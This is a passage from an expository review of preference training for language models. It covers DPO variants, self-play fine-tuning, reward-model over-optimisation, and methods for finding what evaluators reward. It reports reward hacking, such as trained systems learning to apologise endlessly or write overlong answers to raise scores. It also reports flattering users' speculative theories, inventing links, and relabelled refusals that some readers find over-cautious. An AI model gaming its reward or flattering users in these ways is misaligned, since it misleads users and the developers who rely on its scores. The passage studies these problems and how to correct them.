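*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that DPO repeated on newly sampled answers consistently beat the offline version. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. As the system improves, its new answers cover more of the good answers it still has to learn about, while a fixed sample from the starting model may include few of them. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, relying on the starting model's answers can be exponentially less efficient.

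However, the fresh answers still come from the system itself. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online preference training can expose mistakes in how a system ranks its answers, but is limited by what the system produces.

*Humanline* (2025) reports a consensus that online training can reach better results than offline training but needs more computing and time and is less stable. The extra computing and time are greatest when a single answer takes many steps, as when an agent researches a question on the web. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained such an agent with offline DPO instead, using about 21,000 pairs taken from a model's earlier attempts. Semi-online training is a compromise, because the developer can produce answers in large parallel batches between updates. Which method to use is still a practical question in October 2026. For example, the developers of *Apertus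 1.5* (2026), an open model, tested offline DPO, online DPO and combinations of the two.

### Self-play without an evaluator

All these methods need a person or a model to judge which answer is better. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) instead assumes that a demonstration is better than the model's own answer. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model already trained on demonstrations and have it answer the same prompts. They label every demonstration as chosen and every answer by the model as rejected. They then train the model with essentially the DPO loss, using its current version as the reference model. The new version writes new answers, and the process repeats.

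One example prompt is a question about how most commuters travel in Southampton. The demonstration answer includes a disclaimer about having no access to current data, but gives buses as historically the most popular option. The model's first answer gives figures that may well be made up: 55 per cent of commuters drive, 23 per cent use public transport, 12 per cent cycle and 10 per cent walk. After one round of training, the model's answer includes a disclaimer about lacking up-to-date statistics and describes the options without percentages.

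SPIN worked well here because the demonstration was better. But the method moves the model towards the demonstrations even where people would prefer the model's own answer. Suppose the demonstrators use lists in 20 per cent of their answers, the model uses them in 50 per cent, and evaluators mostly prefer lists. SPIN would then make the model use fewer lists, although training on the evaluators' choices would make it use more. According to Chen and colleagues' formula, with one moderate setting, the share of the model's answers with lists would fall from 50 to 33 per cent in the first round, then to 26 and 23 per cent in the next two.

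Each step is smaller because less difference remains, and training stops at 20 per cent. At that point, a given text is equally likely to appear in the data as a demonstration or as the model's own answer. Training raises its probability in the first case and lowers it in the second, so the effects cancel on average. Chen and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, SPIN stops only at this point. They acknowledge that the demonstrations therefore limit how well the model can perform. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, also treats SPIN as a form of imitation that produces a system that performs at the level of the demonstrations.

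The experiments show the same shrinking gains. Over four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points and the second added 1.3. After one round, the model scored about the same as one trained with DPO on 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4, and after two rounds it scored higher. Continuing ordinary imitation training on the same demonstrations added less than a point.

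The paper describes the demonstrations as human, but these experiments used dialogues that other researchers had generated with OpenAI's models. So the results show that a small model can learn more from a stronger model's answers by contrasting them with its own. They are much weaker evidence that a person's answer should always be preferred.

Later work has tried to fix problems that appear as the model's answers approach the demonstrations. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that when the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the terms in the SPIN loss cancel. The loss is then 0.69 whatever the model does, so that pair doesn't keep the model from getting worse. They also found that SPIN could score demonstrations higher than the model's own answers while leaving them less probable. This can happen because SPIN's score measures how much an answer's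 probability has changed since the last round, whereas what the model writes depends on the probability itself.

Their method, T-SPIN, drops the reference model and adds a third answer, written by the model before any self-play. Its loss is:

Loss = ℓ(α log π(demonstration) − α log π(current)) + γ ℓ(α log π(current) − α log π(initial))

Here "current" is the answer from the latest round, ℓ(z) can be −log σ(z) as in DPO, and α and γ are settings that developers choose. The first part ranks the demonstration above the current answer. The second ranks the current answer above the initial one, which gives the model something to learn from when the first part no longer does. With 50,000 demonstrations, T-SPIN did about as well as ordinary imitation training with 200,000. However, the second part adds the assumption that the model's later answers are better than its initial ones. If a round of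 training made the answers worse, T-SPIN would still label them as preferred.

Treating every answer except the demonstration as a loser is especially wasteful when there are many ways to be right. In an example from *FormulaSPIN* (2026), the demonstration is the spreadsheet formula SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5. Plain SPIN penalizes the model's answer even though it is correct. FormulaSPIN runs both formulas and uses the results to tell a real mistake from a difference in style. This works because a program can check a formula. There is no such program for advice about crows, so someone would have to judge whether the model's answer was as good as the demonstration.

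### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Stiennon and colleagues had seen over-optimisation, in which answers get worse while their score stays high, but finding exactly when it begins would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting these judgements by using a model in place of the human evaluators.

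"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a system against each small model and also scored the system's answers with the gold model. The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

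Two simple curves fitted the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and the starting one, and let R be the improvement in the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The numbers a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Broadly, a describes how much optimisation helps early on, and b describes how quickly the benefit declines. For best-of-n, answers are best at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance they are no better than at the start. For reinforcement learning, answers are best at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

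If a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n (both invented values), the gold score peaks when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. Choosing the best of 64 answers would already achieve 92 per cent of the possible gain. A developer using best-of-n would therefore run out of money long before the gold score fell seriously. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the last one and the system can keep moving away from where it began.

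Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls, rather than just levelling off, because the system reaches answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that length is good. The system then writes answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, with systems giving very long answers to questions that needed short ones. If the reward model's errors were well-behaved random noise, the gold score would only rise more slowly than expected, because picking high scores would partly mean picking lucky errors.

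Larger reward models and more data both delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Increasing the system being trained from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made little difference to where the peak came. The larger system started with better answers and had less to gain, but it exploited the reward model to about the same degree.

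Although the KL penalty is popular, in these experiments it had the same effect as stopping the training early. At a given distance from the original system, the trained system had about the same gold score with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings.

The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people. Its judgments never conflict, and it belongs to the same family as the reward models trained on those judgments, so the models may share mistakes that a person would notice. The experiment also can't detect cases where evaluators are misled, because it defines the evaluator's judgments as correct.

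### Remedies and what they cost

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open whether a method without a separate reward model would have the same problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that both PPO and direct methods like DPO reduce the real quality of answers if they change the system too much.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The system being trained learned to keep apologising, which raised its score, until the training collapsed. Most people would notice such a failure quickly, but a gradual drift towards longer or more confident answers is easier to miss.

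The simplest remedy is to train less, either with a stronger KL penalty or by stopping early, but the system may then never learn to produce answers that really are better. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual penalty greatly reduces over-optimisation but also restricts what training can achieve, and proposes a warning signal to help developers decide when to stop. Training less also doesn't correct errors in the reward model's scores. If the model scores apologies too highly, light training will still encourage them, though less than heavy training would.

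Developers can instead make the score harder to exploit, for example by combining several reward models that are unlikely to share every mistake. This requires training and running every model, and *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection as only partial. It also says that more elaborate methods that estimate a reward model's uncertainty are often too complex to use in practice. If the reward models all learned from the same evaluators' choices, they may also all give higher scores for the same irrelevant features.

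Collecting new choices as the system changes addresses the cause more directly, because evaluators then see the strange answers that training has begun to produce. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to four would add about 1.4·b·d, and each further gain of that size would take four times as many rounds. They did not test this calculation, and every round means paying evaluators again. The method in the apology study is meant to avoid that expense by adapting the reward model to changes in the system's internal representations. It needs fewer labels, but developers have to keep updating the reward model during training, and no person checks whether the updates are right.

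Developers can also intervene when the system answers a user. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several models at that point and adjusts how much weight each one gets. To set the weights, developers need a small sample of answers with scores they can trust. In mathematics, they can easily get these scores from known solutions, but open questions still require careful human judgement. Running several models also makes each answer more expensive.

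*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) combines protections against wrong labels, over-optimisation and excessive length in a single DPO loss. In its online experiment, using all three protections gave a higher length-adjusted win rate than using only one. The added terms give developers more settings to tune. A model labelled the new pairs and another model judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice the improvement.

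Even with these methods, developers cannot rely on the reward model's score to judge whether training has worked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the finished system against human judgements not used in training, and also using safety tests and prompts designed to make it fail. Developers adopted this process partly to save evaluators' time, but these checks still require some of it.

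## Finding features in the choices people have made

Developers often discover only after training that a system has learned to apologise or to write at great length. They could have checked the preference pairs before training, since these show whether evaluators kept choosing longer answers or answers with lists.

### Features that researchers name in advance

The simplest method is to name a feature, measure it in both answers of each pair, and compare the result with the choice. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, did this for 13 features. A program counted the words in each answer, for example, while GPT-4o judged most of the other features. The researchers then gave each feature a score:

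Score = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

C is the number of pairs in which the chosen answer had more of the feature, D is the number in which it had less, and T is the number of ties. If people chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 40, length would score 0.2.

One of their datasets was Stiennon and colleagues' set of summary comparisons. People favoured summaries that kept the original post's intent (0.596) and formality (0.594), and slightly disfavoured words that weren't in the post (−0.167). The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write summaries that would earn marks from 1 to 5. Its summaries for higher marks were almost always longer, which gave length a score of 0.978. They also contained more words that weren't in the post (0.472), which people had slightly disfavoured.

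This score is calculated for one feature at a time, so length can appear to matter when evaluators are responding to another feature. Suppose one answer in every pair has a list, and evaluators care only about the list and choose the answer that has it 60 per cent of the time. If the answer with the list is also the longer one in 80 per cent of pairs, the longer answer will win 56 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4).

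Regression avoids this mistake by estimating the effects of several features together. The usual form, logistic regression, predicts a probability:

P(A is chosen) = σ(β₁ × difference in length + β₂ × difference in lists + …)

Each β is a weight, and the regression finds the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is still the Bradley–Terry model, but an answer's score is now a weighted sum of named features instead of the output of a neural network. In the example, the answer with a list wins 60 per cent of the time, whether it is the longer or the shorter one. The regression therefore gives length a weight of 0 and lists a weight of about 0.4.

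LMArena, the public voting site now called Arena, applies a correction of this kind, called style control, to its leaderboard. The site estimates each model's strength by running a regression on visitors' votes. Style control adds differences in length and formatting to that regression, so the estimated strengths leave out the effect of those differences. Suppose one model beats another 60 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.4 in strength, and its longer answers account for 0.3 of that. Style control reduces the gap to 0.1 and the predicted win rate to 52.5 per cent.

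Controlling for length can also remove too much. Some answers are longer because they include a step the user needed, and the regression treats that extra length the same as padding.

A bigger limitation is that these methods find only what somebody thought to measure. Earlier studies, including *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), had already highlighted qualities such as relevance, specificity and formatting. But few researchers would think to check whether evaluators reject fashion advice that mentions the environment.

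### Features that nobody named

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method for finding features without listing them first. Only the last step uses the evaluators' choices.

The researchers first look for ways in which the two answers in a pair tend to differ. They use an OpenAI model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. The result describes how the two answers differ, but a reader can't interpret any of the 1,536 numbers.

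To make the differences readable, they train a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into a code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. Here the code has 32 numbers, one for each feature, and the network sets all but about four of them to zero for an average pair. It rebuilds the difference between the embeddings as a sum:

difference ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

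Each d is a fixed pattern of 1,536 numbers that the network has learned, and each z measures how strongly that pattern appears in this pair. Since the network can use only about four patterns for each pair, it does best when each one captures a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one answer using lists while the other uses paragraphs. The sign of z shows which answer has more of the feature.

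Sparse autoencoders for studying the inside of language models often have tens of thousands of features. Movva and colleagues found that 32 were enough here, because answers to the same prompt differ in relatively few ways. Using 128 didn't improve predictions of people's choices and produced more overlapping features. However, in one dataset the larger network found 72 distinct features while the smaller one found 24, so the 32 features are a summary rather than a complete list.

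In the second step, GPT-5 names each feature by reading five pairs in which it is especially strong and writing a short description of what separates the answers, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits each description better. The researchers keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if that correlation could be due to chance. On average, they kept about 20 of the 32 features. The mean correlation was only 0.33, so a description is a rough guide to what the network has found, and the researchers recommend reading examples before relying on one.

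The third step is a logistic regression for each remaining feature:

P(A is chosen) = σ(α + β × z + γ × difference in length)

The researchers include length because its influence is already well known and could otherwise be attributed to other features. They report each result as the change in an answer's win rate when it has more of a feature than the other answer, rather than less. A change of −31 points means that, at equal length, the answer with more of the feature would win about 34.5 per cent of the time and the other answer 65.5 per cent.

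### What a dataset can measure

The first two steps show which preferences a dataset can measure, regardless of which answers the evaluators chose. If the two answers in each pair always express the same values, whether secular or traditional, the choices can't show which values people prefer. Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" for the features that vary within pairs and "expressed preferences" for those that predict the choices.

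Two of their datasets show why the distinction matters. The people who contributed to PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and these differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with diverse values, and these differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options, or discussed social justice. A developer who wanted to learn about people's values could therefore see, before paying for any labels, that PRISM's pairs would reveal more about people's attitude to refusals than about their values.

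### How much the features explain

The researchers studied seven datasets, and the table covers the five they analysed most closely. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's 2022 data. The Reddit dataset treats the comment with far more upvotes as the chosen answer. The figures are areas under the curve (AUCs). The AUC is the chance that a model gives answer A a higher probability of winning in a pair where the evaluator chose A than in a pair where the evaluator chose B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

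| Dataset | Reward model | Full embedding difference | Sparse features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

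On LMArena, a handful of describable features predicts visitors' votes almost as well as a reward model that uses the whole text, but on HH-RLHF, the features miss most of what the reward model has learned. One reason may be that the method uses only the answers, not the prompt. When the researchers added information about how each answer related to its prompt, the AUC for the full embeddings on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

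Named features may help on the same dataset. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra measurements: length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. All ten models they tested had an AUC below 0.74 without these measurements, and the best result with them was 0.84. The gain is surprisingly large, since the models already had as input the text that the measurements came from.

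Movva and colleagues also checked the features against the reasons people gave. Some Community Alignment evaluators had explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a model judge checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the four active features. The judge found a mention in 60.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for four inactive features picked at random.

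The active features clearly do better, but the test is lenient. The judge counted a match if the explanation mentioned the subject of a feature, even if the evaluator liked what the feature described as a fault. Broad features such as giving concrete, practical suggestions also match many explanations. And people can't always say what influenced them, so a match doesn't prove that either the feature or the explanation is right.

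The features this method finds can't show how much weight evaluators give to truth, because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. They did this partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

### What evaluators rewarded

In every dataset, evaluators liked structured formatting and answers that addressed the question directly. In Community Alignment, concrete and practical suggestions raised the win rate by 36 points, while writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowered it by 48. The agreement between these results and earlier research suggests that the method works.

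Most other preferences appeared in only one dataset. PRISM's participants, who often discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, preferred a neutral tone that avoided partisan language (+9). They disliked definite opinions (−8), but they also disliked answers that declined to take any position (−14). HH-RLHF's annotators disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question (−14), whereas InstructGPT's evaluators apparently liked hedging. A system trained on HH-RLHF might learn to be helpful where it can, or never to admit doubt.

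To compare the datasets, the researchers chose 12 general features and had a model judge look for them in 10,000 pairs from each. A feature that helped an answer get chosen in one dataset often hurt its chances in another. Flippant jokes were liked on Reddit and LMArena but disliked in HH-RLHF. Reddit users liked answers that stressed harms and negative consequences, while Community Alignment's evaluators disliked them. An informal tone was liked on LMArena but was the most disliked of the 12 features in PRISM.

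These contradictions may reflect differences in context rather than in the groups' tastes. A joke under a light-hearted Reddit post differs from a joke in reply to a question about abortion, even if a model judge labels both the same way. But developers often mix several datasets when they train a system, and standard training doesn't take into account which context a preference came from. The preferences may cancel out, or the system may learn a habit from one context and use it in another.

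People also differed within one dataset. Community Alignment identifies its evaluators by number, so the researchers could estimate a separate weight for each person. Evaluators disagreed most about paragraphs versus lists. Lists were much more popular overall, but an estimated 18 per cent of evaluators preferred paragraphs. The researchers let a preference model learn each person's taste on this one feature from up to 16 of their conversations. This improved predictions of the person's other choices by at most 1.1 per cent, but it lets a developer adapt to someone's taste in layout without adapting to their politics.

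### Refusals on LMArena

The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals, which lost 31 points of win rate. Cautious, noncommittal answers lost 21 points and avoiding sexual descriptions lost 14, while headings, lists and bold text gained 19. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Usually one answer had declined a harmful or sexual request and the other had complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. HH-RLHF's evaluators had the opposite preference, and answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points.

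To test what this does to a reward model, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the LMArena votes and measured it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25 per cent. It scored 8.9 per cent, so it had learned to prefer the unsafe answer. They then took the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2 per cent, with no clear change in its other abilities. The method can therefore identify which pairs to change to alter a preference that a reward model learns.

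Swapping the labels also changed LMArena's ratings, by at least 50 points for 16 of 30 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise an even chance of winning to about 66 per cent, and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

However, swapping a label replaces the visitor's judgement with the researchers', and the two sometimes disagree about borderline cases. In one published example, a user asked for an interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who seems to have eaten the others. One model wrote it, and the other declined because the story implied harmful acts. Many readers would think the refusal over-cautious, but relabelling teaches the reward model to prefer it. A developer can use the regression to find the preference, but still has to decide whether it is bad.

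### Principles written by a language model

Inverse Constitutional AI, a method by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), also finds features that nobody has named. Constitutional AI trains a system to follow written principles, and the inverse method tries to recover such principles from people's choices. A language model reads individual pairs and suggests possible reasons the chosen answer won. The method then groups similar reasons and ranks them by using a model to apply them to the pairs. It does not examine how the answers could have differed, so it studies expressed preferences but not measurable ones.

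Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, using the ten strongest features from each on five datasets. Of the 50 features their method produced, 43 were statistically significant predictors of people's choices, compared with 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When both sets were in the same regression, 34 and 21 remained significant. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles, such as answering the question directly and specifically. It missed the preferences for unsafe answers and for formatting in the LMArena data.

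The team that made this comparison also developed one of the two methods, and the measure it chose favours narrow features that don't overlap. A developer who wants a short list of principles might prefer broader features. Each method also found features that added something to the other's, so using both may be better than choosing one.

### Features inside the reward model

The methods described so far explain people's choices without changing the reward model. Other researchers have built the features into the reward model to make its scores easier to interpret.

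Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, do this in a model called SARM. A language model processes text through a series of layers. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the numbers that the middle layer produces at the end of each sentence, and discard the layers after it. The score is then a weighted sum of the features:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

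The weights come from standard Bradley–Terry training on about 80,000 preference pairs, and GPT-4o describes the features afterwards. For example, the weight is positive for a feature described as calculations and programming and negative for one described as harmful actions and advice. Anyone can see how much each feature contributed to a given score.

As before, the feature descriptions can be misleading. One feature with a positive weight is called "ethical considerations", but the examples that activate it include a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. The reward model may therefore be rewarding politeness rather than ethics. Another feature, labelled derogatory and offensive, activates on a harmless joke about sausages.

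SARM's best version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly more than the models its developers compared it with, so making the score readable didn't make it less accurate. The best later reward models have scored higher. Every model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison scored at least 82 on safety, so the reward model trained on relabelled LMArena votes was still far behind.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) aim mainly to reduce computation. They take an existing sparse autoencoder and count how often each feature is active in chosen and in rejected answers. A feature active in 30 per cent of chosen answers and 10 per cent of rejected ones has a difference of 0.2. They keep the 128 features with the largest differences in favour of chosen answers and the 128 with the largest differences in favour of rejected ones. They then train a small network to turn an answer's position along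 these 256 features into a score.

SparseRM matched or beat most ordinary reward models on tests of truthfulness and safety, using 1,000 labelled examples and less than 1 per cent of the usual trainable parameters. But its small network can combine the features in complicated ways, so a feature no longer has a single weight that a developer can look up. The selection also doesn't control for length, so if the chosen answers are usually longer, the 256 selected features can include some that merely accompany long answers.

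### Predicting what training will teach

A feature that predicts people's choices is useful to a developer only if the trained system picks it up. In June 2026, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tested whether it does in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They studied Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, with a sparse autoencoder trained on the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B. Such autoencoders can split one behaviour into many narrow features, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active together.

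They looked at the data in two ways. In the first, they started from a group of features in the answers and looked for subjects on which the chosen answers contained more of them than the rejected answers did. They compared each subject with the rest of the dataset to remove differences found everywhere, such as chosen answers being longer. In the second, they started from a type of prompt and looked at what evaluators rewarded in that situation. This matters for a feature like refusal, because if refusals win more often in the whole dataset, evaluators could approve of refusing only dangerous requests, or harmless ones too.

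The researchers then trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in how much the features changed (an R² of 0.9) for the first view, and 58 per cent for the second. The second task is harder because some types of prompt make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, too little to change the model much.

In some of Dolci's pairs, the preferred answer complies with an unsafe request. After training, the model was more compliant in general, refusing fewer harmful and harmless requests than before. Other groups of pairs rewarded answers that agreed with users' speculative physics theories or gave links on sensitive topics, and those links were almost always invented.

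Bhalla and colleagues also tried to stop the model from learning these habits. One method, reward shaping, subtracts a feature from the score during training:

r′ = r − λ × s

Here, s measures how much of the unwanted feature an answer contains, and λ sets the strength of the correction. This worked better than the alternatives at restoring refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

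The correction worked less well when features were hard to separate. When the researchers tried to reduce only bold text, or only emojis, the model often used less of the other kinds of formatting too. Measuring formatting with the sparse autoencoder made the correction more selective but weaker. Of four habits tied to particular prompts, including the physics flattery, only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount.

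### Why these methods can't show causes

Every method here finds features that correlate with people's choices, but those features may not have caused the choices. Regression controls for another feature only if that feature is included. Movva and colleagues controlled for length but not for which model wrote each answer, so the source confound could affect their results. If the best models on LMArena also use the most headings and lists, formatting will predict wins even if visitors are responding to better content. LMArena's style control does account for the models, but it covers only the features its designers chose.

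Controlling for a feature can also hide a real effect. If evaluators like lists because lists let an answer cover more points, part of the benefit comes through the extra length, and holding length constant removes that part from the estimated effect of lists.

Zhang and colleagues describe SARM's features as causally controllable, because increasing the weight of a safety feature raised the scores of safe answers and left most others unchanged. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of its features by design, so this result shows what causes the score but not what caused an evaluator to choose an answer.

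A system will learn a feature of the chosen answers whether or not that feature caused people to choose them. To show this, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote demonstrations for 5 per cent of prompts to mention goblins, and for another 5 per cent in the preference data they supplied pairs in which the chosen answer mentioned them. The trained model brought up goblins in about half its answers to a set of test questions, although no evaluator had expressed a liking for them. Correlations between features and choices are therefore enough to predict much of what a system will learn, but not to establish what people value.

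The clearest example comes from Community Alignment, where answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points of win rate. Judging from the pairs that Movva and colleagues read, the evaluators seem to have rejected these answers because they didn't address the question. Indifference to the environment is a less likely reason, since 75 per cent of the evaluators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The chosen answer suggested a classic black tuxedo, while the rejected one said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another user wanted help building a first website and received advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy.

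This explanation is plausible, but it is based on reading examples. Politics may still have played a part, since the strength of the dislike varied with evaluators' political views and country. Analyzing prompts about the environment separately would help check the explanation, because the penalty should disappear there if irrelevance was the cause. A more direct test would add or remove the topic without changing the rest of the answer.

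The cause matters because a reward model may learn from these pairs that sustainability is bad, rather than the useful lesson that irrelevant advice is bad. It would then also give lower scores to good answers when someone asks how to heat a house with less fuel.

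## Testing one feature at a time, and training on what is found

To find out whether evaluators reject fashion advice because it mentions sustainability, a researcher can add the topic to an answer, change nothing else, and ask people to choose between the two versions. Researchers call the two versions a counterfactual pair, because the second shows what the answer would have been with one feature changed. If people still reject the version that mentions sustainability, they are rejecting it because of the mention.

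The same test can be run on a reward model with much less effort, because people don't have to judge the answers. The researcher uses the model to score both versions of each answer, subtracts one score from the other and averages the differences over many answers. This average is the feature's effect on the score.

The hard part is making the pairs. Editing thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to change one feature and nothing else. But a model trained to write clean, well-organised text tends to do so whatever the instruction, so it may also correct the spelling or smooth the tone. Some features can't change alone. Making an answer longer, for example, also adds either padding or information.

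### Rewriting the answer twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse. One misspelt review beginning with "It" scored −7.6 on a reward model, and GPT-4o's version beginning with "Great" scored −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the two-point difference can't be attributed to the first letter alone.

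Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with "It" again, and this version, now free of typos, also scored −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is what we would expect, since the first letter of a review shouldn't matter. For an answer y that has the feature, the estimate is:

Effect = R(add(remove(y))) − R(remove(y))

R is the reward model's score, and "add" and "remove" are the two rewriting instructions. If an answer lacks the feature, the researchers add it and then remove it. They average the differences in score over the whole dataset.

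As Reber and colleagues misspelt a larger share of the words, the comparison between originals and single rewrites became less accurate. The simplest method, which compares the average scores of reviews with and without the feature, also became less accurate. The estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

The researchers prove that the method's estimate is right on average if two assumptions hold. First, GPT-4o must make the same kinds of accidental change when it adds the feature as when it removes it. Typos that it fixed only when adding the vowel, for example, would not cancel out. Second, the accidental changes must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length, since a model tends to add material when it lengthens an answer and has to cut some when it shortens one.

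For several leading reward models of the time, simply comparing averages gave much larger estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may come mostly from poor measurement, because long answers in test data also tend to differ in other ways. One reward model, built to correct several biases of an earlier one, had improved less on length than it first appeared, and may have started to penalise complexity instead.

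Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so developers can afford to run such tests routinely. They still have to read some of the rewrites to check that the intended feature changed. The test measures how a score responds to a feature, but developers can't infer from that how strongly a system trained on the score will adopt the feature.

### Which flaws evaluators let pass

In an older experiment, *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted flaws in answers to see whether evaluators would notice. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions correctly, with one minor factual error, with several minor ones, with several major ones, with spelling mistakes, and with bad grammar. GPT-4 wrote each kind at about 100 words and at about 50, which made twelve answers per question. For a question about how to deal with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a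 day. The researchers checked every answer and edited those in which GPT-4 hadn't followed the instructions.

The evaluators were 377 crowdworkers, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and two model judges. Wu and Aji converted their choices into Elo ratings, which start at 1,000. A lead of 100 points predicts a 64 per cent win rate.

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
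|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

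Every group rated the long, correct answer highest, but crowdworkers hardly marked answers down for any flaw. Their ratings imply that the long, correct answer would beat a long answer with several major errors only 59 per cent of the time. They also rated the long answer with major errors above the short, correct one. Experts marked answers down heavily for major errors and largely ignored spelling and grammar. GPT-4 noticed factual errors but marked answers down more for bad grammar than for major errors. It also rated a long answer with several minor errors above a short answer with none, and sometimes preferred a long answer after pointing out its mistakes.

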